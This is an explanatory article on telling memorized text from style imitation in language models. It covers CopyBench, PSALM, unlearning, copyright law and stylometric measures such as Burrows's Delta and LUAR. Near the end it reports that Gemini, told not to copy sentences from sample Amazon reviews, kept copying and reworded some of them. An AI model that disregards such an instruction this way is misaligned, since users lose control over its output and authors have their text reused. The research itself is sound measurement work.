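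A shared template of this length is therefore ordinary grammar. People who have never read OLMo's training data use templates from it about as often as OLMo does, because the same templates are common everywhere. OLMo also learned templates early, which fits this explanation. By its first saved version, after four billion tokens of training, it already predicted them much better than it predicted other six-word runs. It had presumably learned them from many texts rather than from any single one.

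A much longer run of matching tags is far less likely to occur by chance. Suppose that a new sentence has a 40% chance of matching a given text at each tag. Six tags in a row will match about once in 240 attempts, but fifty will match only about once in $10^{20}$. Shaib and colleagues used such long matches to identify what they call *style memorization*. They took passages that occur at least 13,000 times in the training data, prompted OLMo 7B with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether the output had the same sequence of tags as the original. The tags matched for 6.4% of the passages, and the words themselves matched for 5.3%.

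An output with the same words also has the same tags, so exact copies counted as "style-memorized" and made up about five in six of those passages. The others resemble the rent sentence. In one, OLMo reproduced a listing of industrial rents with different prices, which looks like a memorized template with new numbers filled in. In another, it wrote "shy" where the training text had "timid". That training text contains phrases such as "the quarters of annoyance" and reads as if a program had swapped in synonyms to disguise a copied web page. If the data contains several such versions of the page, OLMo's output may be an exact copy of one that the researchers didn't compare it with. In both cases the model was probably drawing on particular, heavily duplicated documents. The gap of 1.1 percentage points measures near-verbatim copying, and "style memorization" is a misleading name for it.

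### Retold plots and characters

A model can also retell a novel event by event in entirely new words. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures both this kind of copying and literal copying.

The literal test uses 758 passages from 16 novels. A model receives 200 words and continues them. The output counts as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book is above 0.8. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The rent continuation shares 13 of its 15 words with Vane's in this way and scores 0.87, so it would count as a copy. The gloves continuation scores 0.25.

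For the non-literal test, the researchers took CliffsNotes study-guide summaries of 118 novels and had GPT-4 extract about twenty key events from each. They gave the model under test the beginning of a story based on one of these events and instructed it to write an original story. A smaller language model then checked which of the novel's events appeared in the result. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three of the novel's characters whom the prompt had not mentioned.

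| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, exact matches blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

(The abstract gives 5.9% for non-literal copying by Llama 3 70B, which matches neither figure in the detailed results.)

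The fourth row uses the blocking method of Ippolito and colleagues, which almost eliminated literal copying but had no real effect on the copying of plots and characters. When Mixtral 8x7B was trained as an assistant, its literal copying fell from 1.0% to 0.1%, but its event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. A low score for copied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't retelling somebody's story.

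The event scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues compared the automatic checker with human annotators, who judged that about a third of the events it reported were not in the story. For names, the figure was only 7%. Checker errors probably do not explain the result for Llama 3 70B, because the same checker put only 0.2% of Llama 2 7B's stories above the threshold. But the main experiments include no novels published after the models were trained, so they do not directly measure how often a story would share six events with an unseen book. Some sharing is likely, since the prompt supplies an event from the plot and some events lead naturally to others. For example, a story that opens with a shipwreck will often go on to an island and a rescue.

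A bigger difficulty is that a model could retell *Harry Potter* without having trained on a page of the novel. Reviews, encyclopedia entries, fan sites and study guides all describe the plots of popular novels, and CopyBench took its own list of events from CliffsNotes. Larger models also answered more questions about the books correctly, with scores rising from 18.6 out of 100 for Llama 3 8B to 40.0 for the 70B model. CopyBench's non-literal scores are good evidence that a model has learned a story and will reuse it when asked for an original one, but weak evidence that it memorized the novel's text.

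*Anchored Decoding* (2026) later added a baseline for the literal test. It reuses the 16 novels and scores outputs with six measures of overlap. It estimates how low these scores can go without loss of fluency by measuring the overlap of a model it treats as safe. A similar baseline for events, based on novels the model could not have known about, would remove much of the doubt about the non-literal scores.

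### Style scored by a language model

CopyBench leaves out narrative voice and sentence style, which are hard to reduce to a checklist. To judge them, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built PSALM, a framework that has GPT-5-nano compare a source text with an output in stages. For writing style, the model considers vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical habits, organization and tone, then chooses one of five verdicts, scored 0 ("clearly different"), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 ("near-identical"). Other evaluators cover narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional worlds, and four more check for legal exceptions such as parody and quotation.

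Scharrenberg and Sun tested the judge on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent each level of similarity. They ran it five times on each pair, and about 95% of its scores were within 0.1 of the intended score. This shows that the judge applies its instructions consistently. They acknowledge that it does not show whether lawyers or literary scholars would agree with the scores, since none took part.

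For the main experiment, the researchers had language models translate passages from works by eleven pre-1900 Dutch authors into modern Dutch and English. They made about 500 question-answer pairs. Each question was a request for a scene in the style of the author or work and mentioned characters, settings or events from it, and the answer was the real passage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model, for ten passes over these pairs.

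Finally, they tried to make the model forget roughly 130 of the pairs. They used Negative Preference Optimisation, which lowers the probability of the chosen texts and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on the others. The table gives the average scores for the works to be forgotten.

| Similarity to the source | Original model (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After unlearning (both languages) |
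|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | Exact match 0; BLEU and ROUGE-L about 0.15–0.20 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | About 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | About 0.15–0.35 |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning caused stylistic appropriation "extending beyond verbatim memorisation", and that stylistic memorization is a distinct phenomenon. The scores after fine-tuning can't support this. The researchers prompted the model with questions from its training, and it answered with the training passages nearly every time. A competent judge comparing identical passages had to give scores near 1 for style, voice, characters and plot. These results show that the model memorized its answers and that the judge can recognize identical texts.

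The results after unlearning are better evidence, and the researchers call them the clean test. The exact copies were gone, but the style scores were still higher than the original model's, especially in Dutch, where they had started at 0.08. The model may have kept some of the source's style without its exact wording.

There are several other explanations, though. The wording scores had not returned to their starting level either. The three measures averaged between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 0.05 or less in the original model, so some similarity of wording remained along with the similarity of style. Readers also can't conclude that style fell less than wording by comparing the scores directly, because a BLEU score of 0.2 and a PSALM verdict of 0.3 measure different things. On PSALM's scale, 0.3 means "somewhat different" with limited similarities.

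A more serious problem is that the models received different prompts. According to the paper's description of its method, the original model received prompts about abstract scenarios and themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received the training questions, which named the source's characters or described its events and asked for its style. Even a model that had never seen the passages would probably have scored higher with those questions. Some of the apparent trace of training may therefore be copying from the prompt, and the experiment cannot show how much.

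Scharrenberg and Sun also report that no unlearned model was statistically equivalent to the original one. But the detailed results they cite compare the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on works the models were supposed to keep. The unlearned models still copied about half the passages from those works exactly, so copying is again an obvious cause of their high style scores. In any case, a failed equivalence test would not settle the question, because the test can fail when the data are too variable.

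It is also unclear whose style the scores measure. The model was trained on machine translations, which may share phrasing habits that come from the translating models rather than from any Dutch novelist. Scharrenberg and Sun mention this possibility but did not control for it.

PSALM lets researchers score resemblances that word counts cannot capture. To show that a model had learned a style separately from the passages, they would need to give every version of the model the same prompts, ask for scenes that are in none of the books, and compare the results with other passages by the same author and by other authors. The experiment shows only that unlearning removed exact copies more completely than other signs of training.

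### Style and protected expression in law

Both Chen et al. and Scharrenberg and Sun cite copyright law to justify their choice of measures. Copyright protects expression beyond exact wording, but not ideas or style, so these scores have legal meaning only if they measure similarity in protected expression.

In the United States the test for infringement is *substantial similarity*, which courts apply in different ways. Lemley and Cooper describe the two-part test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which compares the works objectively and also considers how an audience responds to them. Infringement has long included non-literal copying. Chen and colleagues quote a 1930 decision, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, in which the court explained that under a purely literal rule "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The court also described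 how any story fits a series of increasingly general patterns as one leaves out more of its incidents. Copyright can protect a detailed sequence of events as expression, but a bare outline is an idea that anyone may use.

Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, which summarizes a 2025 report by the US Copyright Office, notes that copyright does not protect style. Chen and colleagues say that copying an author's style can infringe, which is too broad for style alone, though works that imitate a style often take protected details as well. Style may still matter to whether training on a work was fair use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, quotes the Office's view that stylistic imitation "may impact the creator's market" even if the output is not substantially similar to any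 one work. The Office's view does not bind the courts.

Scharrenberg and Sun built PSALM on the premise that EU law also applies a test of substantial similarity, one that extends to stylistic choices. A December 2025 ruling points to a narrower test. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a court must determine whether creative elements of the protected work are recognizable in the other one, and it is irrelevant whether the two make the same overall visual impression. The dispute was about furniture, but the Court applied the same standard of originality as for other kinds of work. Crowell & Moring's *Creativity You Can Use* adds that even a small part can infringe if it embodies the author's creativity. A single copied sentence could therefore matter more than a high average score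 for style, which does not identify any particular element the model copied.

EU law also permits some open imitation that uses protected elements. In April 2026 the Court ruled on the exception for pastiche in a case about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), the exception can cover an "overt stylistic imitation" if the new work differs noticeably from the old one and engages with it in a recognizable artistic dialogue. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. Edit distance and style scores cannot distinguish open imitation from concealed imitation, because the difference depends on what a person familiar with the original would recognize.

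*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) therefore recommends treating benchmark scores as signals for developers to investigate further, not as findings of infringement, which also depend on access to the work and on defences such as fair use. European courts may soon have a more specific rule. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, notes that the Court of Justice could use *Like Company v Google*, a publisher's case about a chatbot, to develop an infringement test for AI outputs.

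## What stylometry measures in generated text

A language model assigns PSALM's style scores. Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, instead uses word counts or neural networks trained to tell many writers apart. Scholars and forensic linguists mostly use it to judge who wrote a disputed text. A classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, note that Hamilton's use of "upon" may be enough to distinguish his essays from Madison's.

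Small habits of this kind are hard to fake because imitators tend to copy the ones that stand out. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and did the same, but his had a different grammatical function, which helped forensic linguists work out that the emails weren't hers.

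We know which program produced a language model's output, but not whether the model composed the sentences or memorized them, and stylometry was not designed to determine this.

### Burrows's Delta

The best-known stylometric measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002. It uses only the most frequent words in a collection of texts, which are mostly function words such as "the" and "of". Raw frequencies would let "the" swamp everything else, so Delta first standardizes them. If word $i$ has frequency $f_i(T)$ in text $T$, and its frequency across the collection has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then its z-score is

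$$z_i(T) = \frac{f_i(T) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A z-score of 2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations more often than the average text does. Delta, as *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines it, is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts or groups of texts:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(A) - z_i(B) \right|$$

Here is an invented calculation for Hester Vane with three words. The frequencies are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

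| Text | "the" | "and" | "if" | Delta from Vane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: mean, standard deviation | 60, 8 | 30, 5 | 2.0, 0.5 | |
| Vane's other novels | 52 (−1.0) | 37.5 (1.5) | 3.0 (2.0) | 0 |
| Chapter copied from a Vane novel | 54 (−0.75) | 39 (1.8) | 2.8 (1.6) | 0.32 |
| New chapter in Vane's style | 56 (−0.5) | 34 (0.8) | 3.3 (2.6) | 0.60 |
| Chapter by another novelist | 66 (0.75) | 27 (−0.6) | 1.8 (−0.4) | 2.08 |

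The new chapter's three differences are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.60. The imitator uses "if" too often and doesn't use "and" quite enough, but the chapter is still much closer to Vane's writing than the other novelist's work is. The copied chapter doesn't score zero because an author's word frequencies vary from chapter to chapter. Real applications use hundreds of words, so no single word matters much.

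Later versions of Delta replace the mean difference with the angle between the two lists of z-scores. Suppose a text's deviations are each half the size of Vane's, with z-scores of −0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Its ordinary Delta from Vane is 0.75, but the angle is zero because the deviations are in the same proportions. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) traced the newer version's better results to this change and concluded that the evidence of authorship lies in the pattern of deviations across the frequent words, more than in their size or in any particular word.

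A short copied passage also has little effect on a Delta score. A run of 50 tokens makes up about 3.7% of a thousand-word story. If the rest of the story used "if" at the average rate of 2.0 per thousand words and the copied part used it at Vane's rate of 3.0, the story's overall rate would be 2.04. That difference would be too small to detect, although 50 copied tokens would meet the usual standard for extraction.

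### Character n-grams and authorship embeddings

Character n-grams are runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The phrase "as if" contains three runs of three characters: "as" with the space after it, "s i", and "if" with the space before it. These runs capture word endings, contractions, spelling and punctuation, so nobody has to decide in advance which habits matter. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, used the 10,000 most common runs of three to five characters in a large collection of essays. They weighted each run by its frequency in the text and by the logarithm of $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $N_g$ is the number that contain the run, so a run that occurs in every text has a weight of zero.

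Authorship embeddings leave the choice of features to a neural network, which learns them from texts by many people. A widely used example is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). To compare two texts, a researcher computes the cosine distance between their vectors:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The distance means little until someone has calibrated it on texts of known authorship. Gupta and Ishihara drew 2,144 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person and 2,144 by different people. With LUAR, the average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and a cut-off of 0.265 separated them best. The two groups overlapped, so any cut-off misclassifies some pairs. The best cut-off ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 across the six embedding models they compared. A value that suits 700-word product reviews may also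 be wrong for chapters of a novel.

Forensic linguists often turn the score into a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting such a score if the two texts have the same author, divided by its probability if they have different authors. The logarithm of this ratio is positive when the evidence favours the same author and negative when it favours different ones.

### Topic in the style score

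People tend to return to the same topics, so a network that learns to recognize writers may partly learn to recognize their topics. For example, a cycling enthusiast is easier to identify by mentions of bicycles than by comma use.

To measure imitation, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, asked models to write a text from a summary of something a real person had written. The models received either the summary alone or the summary with five samples of the person's writing. A verification model, trained to judge whether two texts have the same author, then compared each output with the person's original text.

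The verification model accepted 93% to 94% of the news articles and about 85% of the emails written by models given no samples. A summary written by GPT-4.1 can carry very little of a journalist's style, so most of the news acceptances must come from shared content or from the general manner of news writing. Giving the models five samples raised the news rate by only one to four percentage points. A useful control would have compared each output with another journalist's article on the same event.

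The usual remedy is *content masking*. One method, POSNoise, replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with tags but keeps function words and punctuation. The gulls sentence would become roughly "my NOUN VERB the NOUN ADVERB, as if one of them might VERB him NOUN". This removes the father and the gulls and leaves a construction that Vane might use about anything. The rent sentence becomes the same string. Masking therefore makes a style score a fairer test of authorship, but it discards the words that would best show whether a sentence is a copy.

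### Why a copied passage passes the test

An authorship test estimates who wrote a text. If a model outputs a page from one of Vane's novels, the correct answer is Vane, so an accurate test should accept the page, and a more accurate one will accept it more reliably. A perfect imitation would also pass, since by definition its measured features have the same distribution as those of her own writing. Making the test more accurate therefore cannot solve the problem of telling imitation from memorized text.

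Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly. Let $s$ be the style score of an output that is either copied from the author or a new imitation. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid s)}{P(\text{imitated} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{copied})}{P(s \mid \text{imitated})} \times \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{imitated})}$$

For a perfect imitator, the first fraction on the right is 1 at every score, so the test does not change the odds.

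Real models imitate imperfectly, so authorship scores carry some information about whether a passage was copied. Suppose that 90% of copied passages pass an authorship test but only 30% of imitations do. A pass then triples the odds of copying. If one output in a hundred is copied, the probability that a passing output was copied is about 3%. A failure is more informative, because it divides the odds by seven. An output that scores as very unlike Vane's writing probably isn't a page copied from her, although it could still contain one of her sentences.

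How much a high score should raise suspicion therefore depends on how well models imitate when they are not copying.

### Phrases as evidence of style

Shared n-grams are used to measure copying, but authorship analysts also use them as evidence of who wrote a text. This makes it difficult to measure habits with stylometry and copying separately with n-gram counts.

Their method is *n-gram tracing*. Jack Grieve and colleagues introduced it to study the Bixby letter, a short letter of condolence that carries Abraham Lincoln's name but may be the work of his secretary John Hay. The analyst lists the distinct n-grams in the disputed text and checks how many also occur in each candidate's known writings. Zeng and Nini used runs of nine characters and measured the overlap with the Simpson coefficient. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct n-grams in the two texts, the coefficient is

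$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

A run of nine characters is long enough to hold "as if the" or "as if one". Without masking, the copied continuation scores 1 against Vane's original sentence about the gulls. The rent continuation scores 0.72 because 46 of its 64 nine-character runs appear in the original. The gloves continuation scores 0 because the longest run it shares with the original is eight characters. If it were compared with a whole novel full of "as if the", however, it would score above 0, and an analyst would count the match as evidence that Vane had written it.

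Andrea Nini's book *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* (2023) offers an explanation for why the method works. In this theory, a person's grammar consists partly of word sequences that have become ready-made units through repeated use. Each person has a different set of these units because no two people have had the same experience of language. Individual style would then consist partly of stored phrases in people as well as in machines.

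If the theory is right, short shared phrases such as "as if the" count as evidence of both style and copying, so an analyst who adds a high style score to a high count of short n-grams has partly counted the same evidence twice. No match length rules out habit, since some writers reuse whole sentences, as the Amazon reviewers did. Longer matches are less likely to come from habit, but how much less depends on the writer.

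### How well models imitate ordinary writers

The experiment by Wang and colleagues covered news, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 authors, and it shows how much the results depend on the measure. In a follow-up on a subset of the texts, they scored the same outputs with several measures, including the verification model and an attribution model, which succeeded if the right author was among its five best guesses. They also built a profile of each author from explicit features, such as word categories and syntactic patterns, and measured how often a text was closer to its target author's profile than to those of other authors. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each of which had five writing samples.

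| Genre | Accepted by verification model | Author among five best guesses | Closer to the author's style profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Emails | 95% | 69% | 72% |
| Forum posts | 68% | 35% | 72% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% | 83% |

The three columns have different chance levels, so the percentages in a row aren't directly comparable, but the rankings within each column are. Judged by the first column, models imitate journalists almost perfectly and bloggers hardly at all, but judged by the last, bloggers are the easiest to imitate, and imitations of their posts score about as high as the real ones (82%). Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle with informal writing. The verification scores support that, but shared content inflated these scores the most for news. It is safer to conclude that samples help, since adding five roughly doubled the acceptance rate for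 blogs, from 8–10% to 17–21% in the main experiment. Going from two samples to ten made little further difference.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether models copied from the samples in the prompt. To check content, they compared the outputs with the original texts, and the ROUGE-L scores for models given samples averaged only 0.23 to 0.26. CopyBench counted a passage as a literal copy if it scored above 0.8. Wholesale reproduction of the originals was therefore uncommon, though an average can hide a few cases.

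Zeng and Nini treated the question as a forensic problem. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text so that it appeared to be the target's. The targets came from three collections: emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and online chats, and tweets. Within each collection, every target was paired with the same source text, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. The four prompting methods ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and passages and voted on them.

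The imitations went through six authorship tests, including n-gram tracing, LUAR and LambdaG. LambdaG masks the content words and measures whether the remaining sequence is more probable under a model of the target's grammar than under models of other people's. Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the imitations generally failed the tests. No prompting method was consistently better than the others, and the elaborate procedure did no better than the single-sentence prompt.

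Some tests even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations, in relative terms. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people and wrongly attributed at least two in five of them to the target author. Passing such a test is therefore very weak evidence of good imitation, let alone of copying.

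Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and were less repetitive than the targets' own writing. This probably explains the rejections, because the texts contained too few of the recurring sequences that n-gram tracing relies on. The neural tests may also have responded to a general machine-like quality in the prose, so a low score could reflect a difference from human writing in general rather than from the target's writing in particular. Zeng and Nini did not check separately for copying, but their results make extensive copying from the samples unlikely, since copied phrases would have raised the n-gram tracing scores.

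GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later models show a similar tendency. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. All three reduced the share of function words and first-person pronouns and made the vocabulary more varied. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice made these changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them. Revising is easier than imitation because the author's sentences are in the prompt and the model could keep them. A model that changes an author's use of function words even when revising is unlikely to match it exactly in new prose.

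### The 99.9% result

Jemama and Kumar reached a much more favourable conclusion about imitation. They tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on student essays, with about 1,000 authors for each model and type of prompt. When a model received only statistics about the author's style, their verifier accepted at most 7% of its essays. With one sample paragraph, it accepted 68% to 95%, and with two, 91% to 100%. When the model continued the first half of a real essay, the headline figure for agreement with the author's style was 99.9%, and the detailed results ranged from 96.9% to 100%.

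The verifier needs no training beyond a collection of known pairs. It computes the distance $d^*$ between two texts, then $S$, the share of known same-author pairs that are farther apart than $d^*$, and $D$, the share of known different-author pairs that are closer together than $d^*$. If $S$ is greater than $D$, it attributes both texts to the same author. On human essays, it was right 97.5% of the time.

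The verifier probably doesn't mainly measure style, though. Jemama and Kumar built their pairs from the first and last 500 words of essays, so a same-author pair was apparently two parts of one essay, on one subject. Their method uses character n-grams and a sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but their distance formula contains only the encoder's vectors. van Nuenen used the same encoder to confirm that the revised stories had kept their *meaning*. The cosine similarity between originals and revisions averaged 0.84 to 0.90, which corresponds to distances of 0.10 to 0.16. Jemama and Kumar's same-author pairs clustered around 0.25. By that standard, the revisions would easily have passed as the work of the original authors, even though their style had changed so much that stylometric matching could link at most about one in seven to its source.

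Topic probably explains much of the 99.9%, since a continuation of an essay about tax policy will also be about tax policy. It explains the one-sample results less well, because Jemama and Kumar told the models to write about a different subject. The models may not have fully followed that instruction, and they may have reused phrases from the sample paragraph, but some of the agreement could well be imitation of style.

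The continuation prompt produced the best imitation score, but it is also the most likely to bring out memorized text, and extraction tests use the same kind of prompt. A model that had memorized an essay could have continued it with the original second half and received the highest score for style. Jemama and Kumar did not compare the continuations with the original second halves. Memorization probably explains no more than a small part of the result, because models rarely continue an ordinary training document word for word.

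They also measured *perplexity*, which indicates how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 15 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Under GPT-2, the human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the generated ones 15.2, though another passage in the paper gives 16.07 for the generated essays. Jemama and Kumar infer that a text can match an author's style and still be recognizably artificial.

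The gap is also modest evidence against wholesale copying. A human essay copied from the training data should be about as hard for GPT-2 to predict as other human essays, unless GPT-2 had memorized it too. This argument may not hold for the continuations, because the breakdown by prompt type omits them. An average would also hide a few copied sentences in otherwise predictable prose.

### Choosing whose style to test

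Experiments on literary imitation usually use famous authors, because readers know their styles and long samples are easy to get. But imitation is hardest to separate from memorization with these authors, because their books occur many times in the training data, alongside quotations, study guides and parodies. As Zeng and Nini point out, a model that writes like such an author may have memorized the author's work.

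GPT-4o's stories in the style of Ernest Hemingway averaged 13.5 words per sentence, close to the 14.2 of *The Old Man and the Sea*. But they used about 478 different words in every thousand, compared with 346 in the novel. When the prompt included 15,000 words of the novel, the figure fell to 427. In a cluster analysis of the thousand most frequent words, the novel was closer to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* than to any of the imitations, so the stories were clearly not long extracts from Hemingway. It is less clear why the excerpt brought the stories closer to the novel. GPT-4o may have picked up the style from the prompt, reused phrases from it, or remembered more of the novel, which it had very likely seen in training. The comparison did not include a search for shared passages.

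Fame can also bias the models used to measure style. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned language models to identify who wrote passages of 20 to 50 words, taken from 81 novels that 27 authors published between 1839 and 1937. They left one novel by each author out of the fine-tuning. The two best models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, named the right author more than half the time overall, but every method did worse on the withheld novels. The two models were still right about 24% of the time on those novels, roughly 6.5 times chance, so they had learned something about each author that carried over to another book.

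Further analysis suggested that Llama 3 also drew on text it had memorized in its original training, while Flan-T5 learned the authors' styles during fine-tuning. Even if a Victorian classic is withheld from fine-tuning, it was almost certainly in the original training data. A language model that judges imitations of Dickens may likewise be relying on memorized passages when it seems to recognize his style.

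Obscure writers are better subjects because a model has had fewer chances to memorize their writing, but that writing may still be in the training data. The Enron employees, for example, were private people, yet their emails have been public for two decades and are among the most widely used collections in authorship research.

The strongest choice is a writer whose work appeared only after the model's training data was collected. If the model imitates that writer well from samples, the style and any shared phrases must come from the prompt or from general knowledge of English, and a researcher can search the prompt for copied text. But this experiment measures how well a model picks up a new style. It cannot show whether the model learned Hester Vane's style in training without also storing her sentences. To test that, a researcher would need to count the phrases that a new Vane novel, published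 after the training cutoff, shares with her earlier books.

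## Using style and overlap measures together

The number of phrases a text shares with an author's books is evidence of whether a model repeated existing sentences, and a style score is evidence of whether the text reads like the author. Anyone who claims that a model imitated Hester Vane without copying her needs both kinds of evidence, so some researchers now measure both on the same output.

Together, the two measures have four possible results. In the table, "much long overlap" means more or longer matching passages than in a comparison text, which is usually other work by the same author.

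| | Little long overlap | Much long overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Close style match | Supports style imitation. It could still be near-verbatim copying, or copying from a text outside the search. | Supports copying from the author. It leaves open whether the words came from the prompt or the weights, and whether the rest is a good imitation. |
| Poor style match | Supports a failed imitation. The weights may still hold passages that this prompt did not bring out. | Supports copying from another writer, stock text such as a licence, or a short copied passage in generic prose. |

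The gloves sentence belongs at the top left and the gulls sentence at the top right. The rent sentence could go in either cell because its longest run from the novel is eight words, which a search for runs of ten would miss. A page of Vane's prose can also fall at the bottom right if it is part of a long, otherwise generic story.

For detecting copying, the overlap count does most of the work. Take the invented rates used earlier for an authorship test, which 90% of copied passages and 30% of imitations pass, with one output in a hundred copied. Suppose also that long overlap appears in 95% of copied passages and 1% of imitations, and that the two measures err independently. The odds that an output with a close style match and long overlap is a copy are then

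$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.90}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \approx 2.9$$

which is a probability of about 74%. Overlap alone would give 49%. An output with a close style match and no long overlap has only a 0.15% probability of being a copy. These figures are optimistic, because an author's recurring phrases raise both measures at once. The style score matters more for a different reason: without it, a model that ignored Vane and wrote bland prose would look just as original as a model that imitated her well.

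### Copied reviews that passed as imitation

Gupta and Ishihara applied both measures to impersonations of Amazon reviewers. From 2,144 people with at least six reviews in a public research collection, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike according to LUAR. They split six reviews by each person into two groups of three. A model received one group as samples and wrote a review of 600 to 900 words about a product category the samples did not cover. A simple prompt only told the model to learn the style, while a complex prompt added advice on rhythm, vocabulary and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With 100 people, two groups per person and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews.

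A review passed as the author's work if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.2648, the cut-off from the larger collection. The researchers then counted the sentences each review shared with its samples.

| Text | Passed as the author | Exact sentence matches (simple / complex prompt) | Closest sentence pair (simple / complex prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 / 690 | 0.917 / 0.902 |
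| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 | 0.226 / 0.269 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 / 2 | 0.218 / 0.089 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 / 47 | 0.288 / 0.280 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 / 1 | 0.294 / 0.095 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 / 3 | 0.146 / 0.159 |
| The reviewers themselves | | 58 | 0.330 |

The last column uses the Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word runs that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. The gulls and rent continuations score 9/17, or 0.53. For each reviewer, the researchers took the score of the most similar pair of sentences, then averaged these scores across reviewers. Gemini averaged above 0.9, so it copied at least one sentence whole or almost whole for nearly every reviewer.

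Gemini was by far the best mimic when judged by style alone. It wrote 200 reviews for each prompt, and each review contained between three and four sentences copied exactly from the samples, plus nearly as many that were at least 85% identical to a sample sentence. Some copies were things any customer might write, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Others were more particular, as when Gemini took one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

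The instruction not to copy had little effect on Gemini. Exact matches fell from 743 to 690, but sentences in the 85% band rose from 642 to 681, and those between 70% and 84% rose from 1,013 to 1,168. The pass rate rose from 29% to 36%. Gemini seems to have kept copying but changed the wording of some copied sentences.

The bottom row of the table is the *within-author baseline*. Gupta and Ishihara obtained it by comparing each person's first three reviews with the other three, which covered different product categories. Reviewers have favourite sentences, and a good imitator might be right to reuse a few of them. Without the baseline, nobody could tell whether 40 exact matches indicated copying or were normal for text in these people's style.

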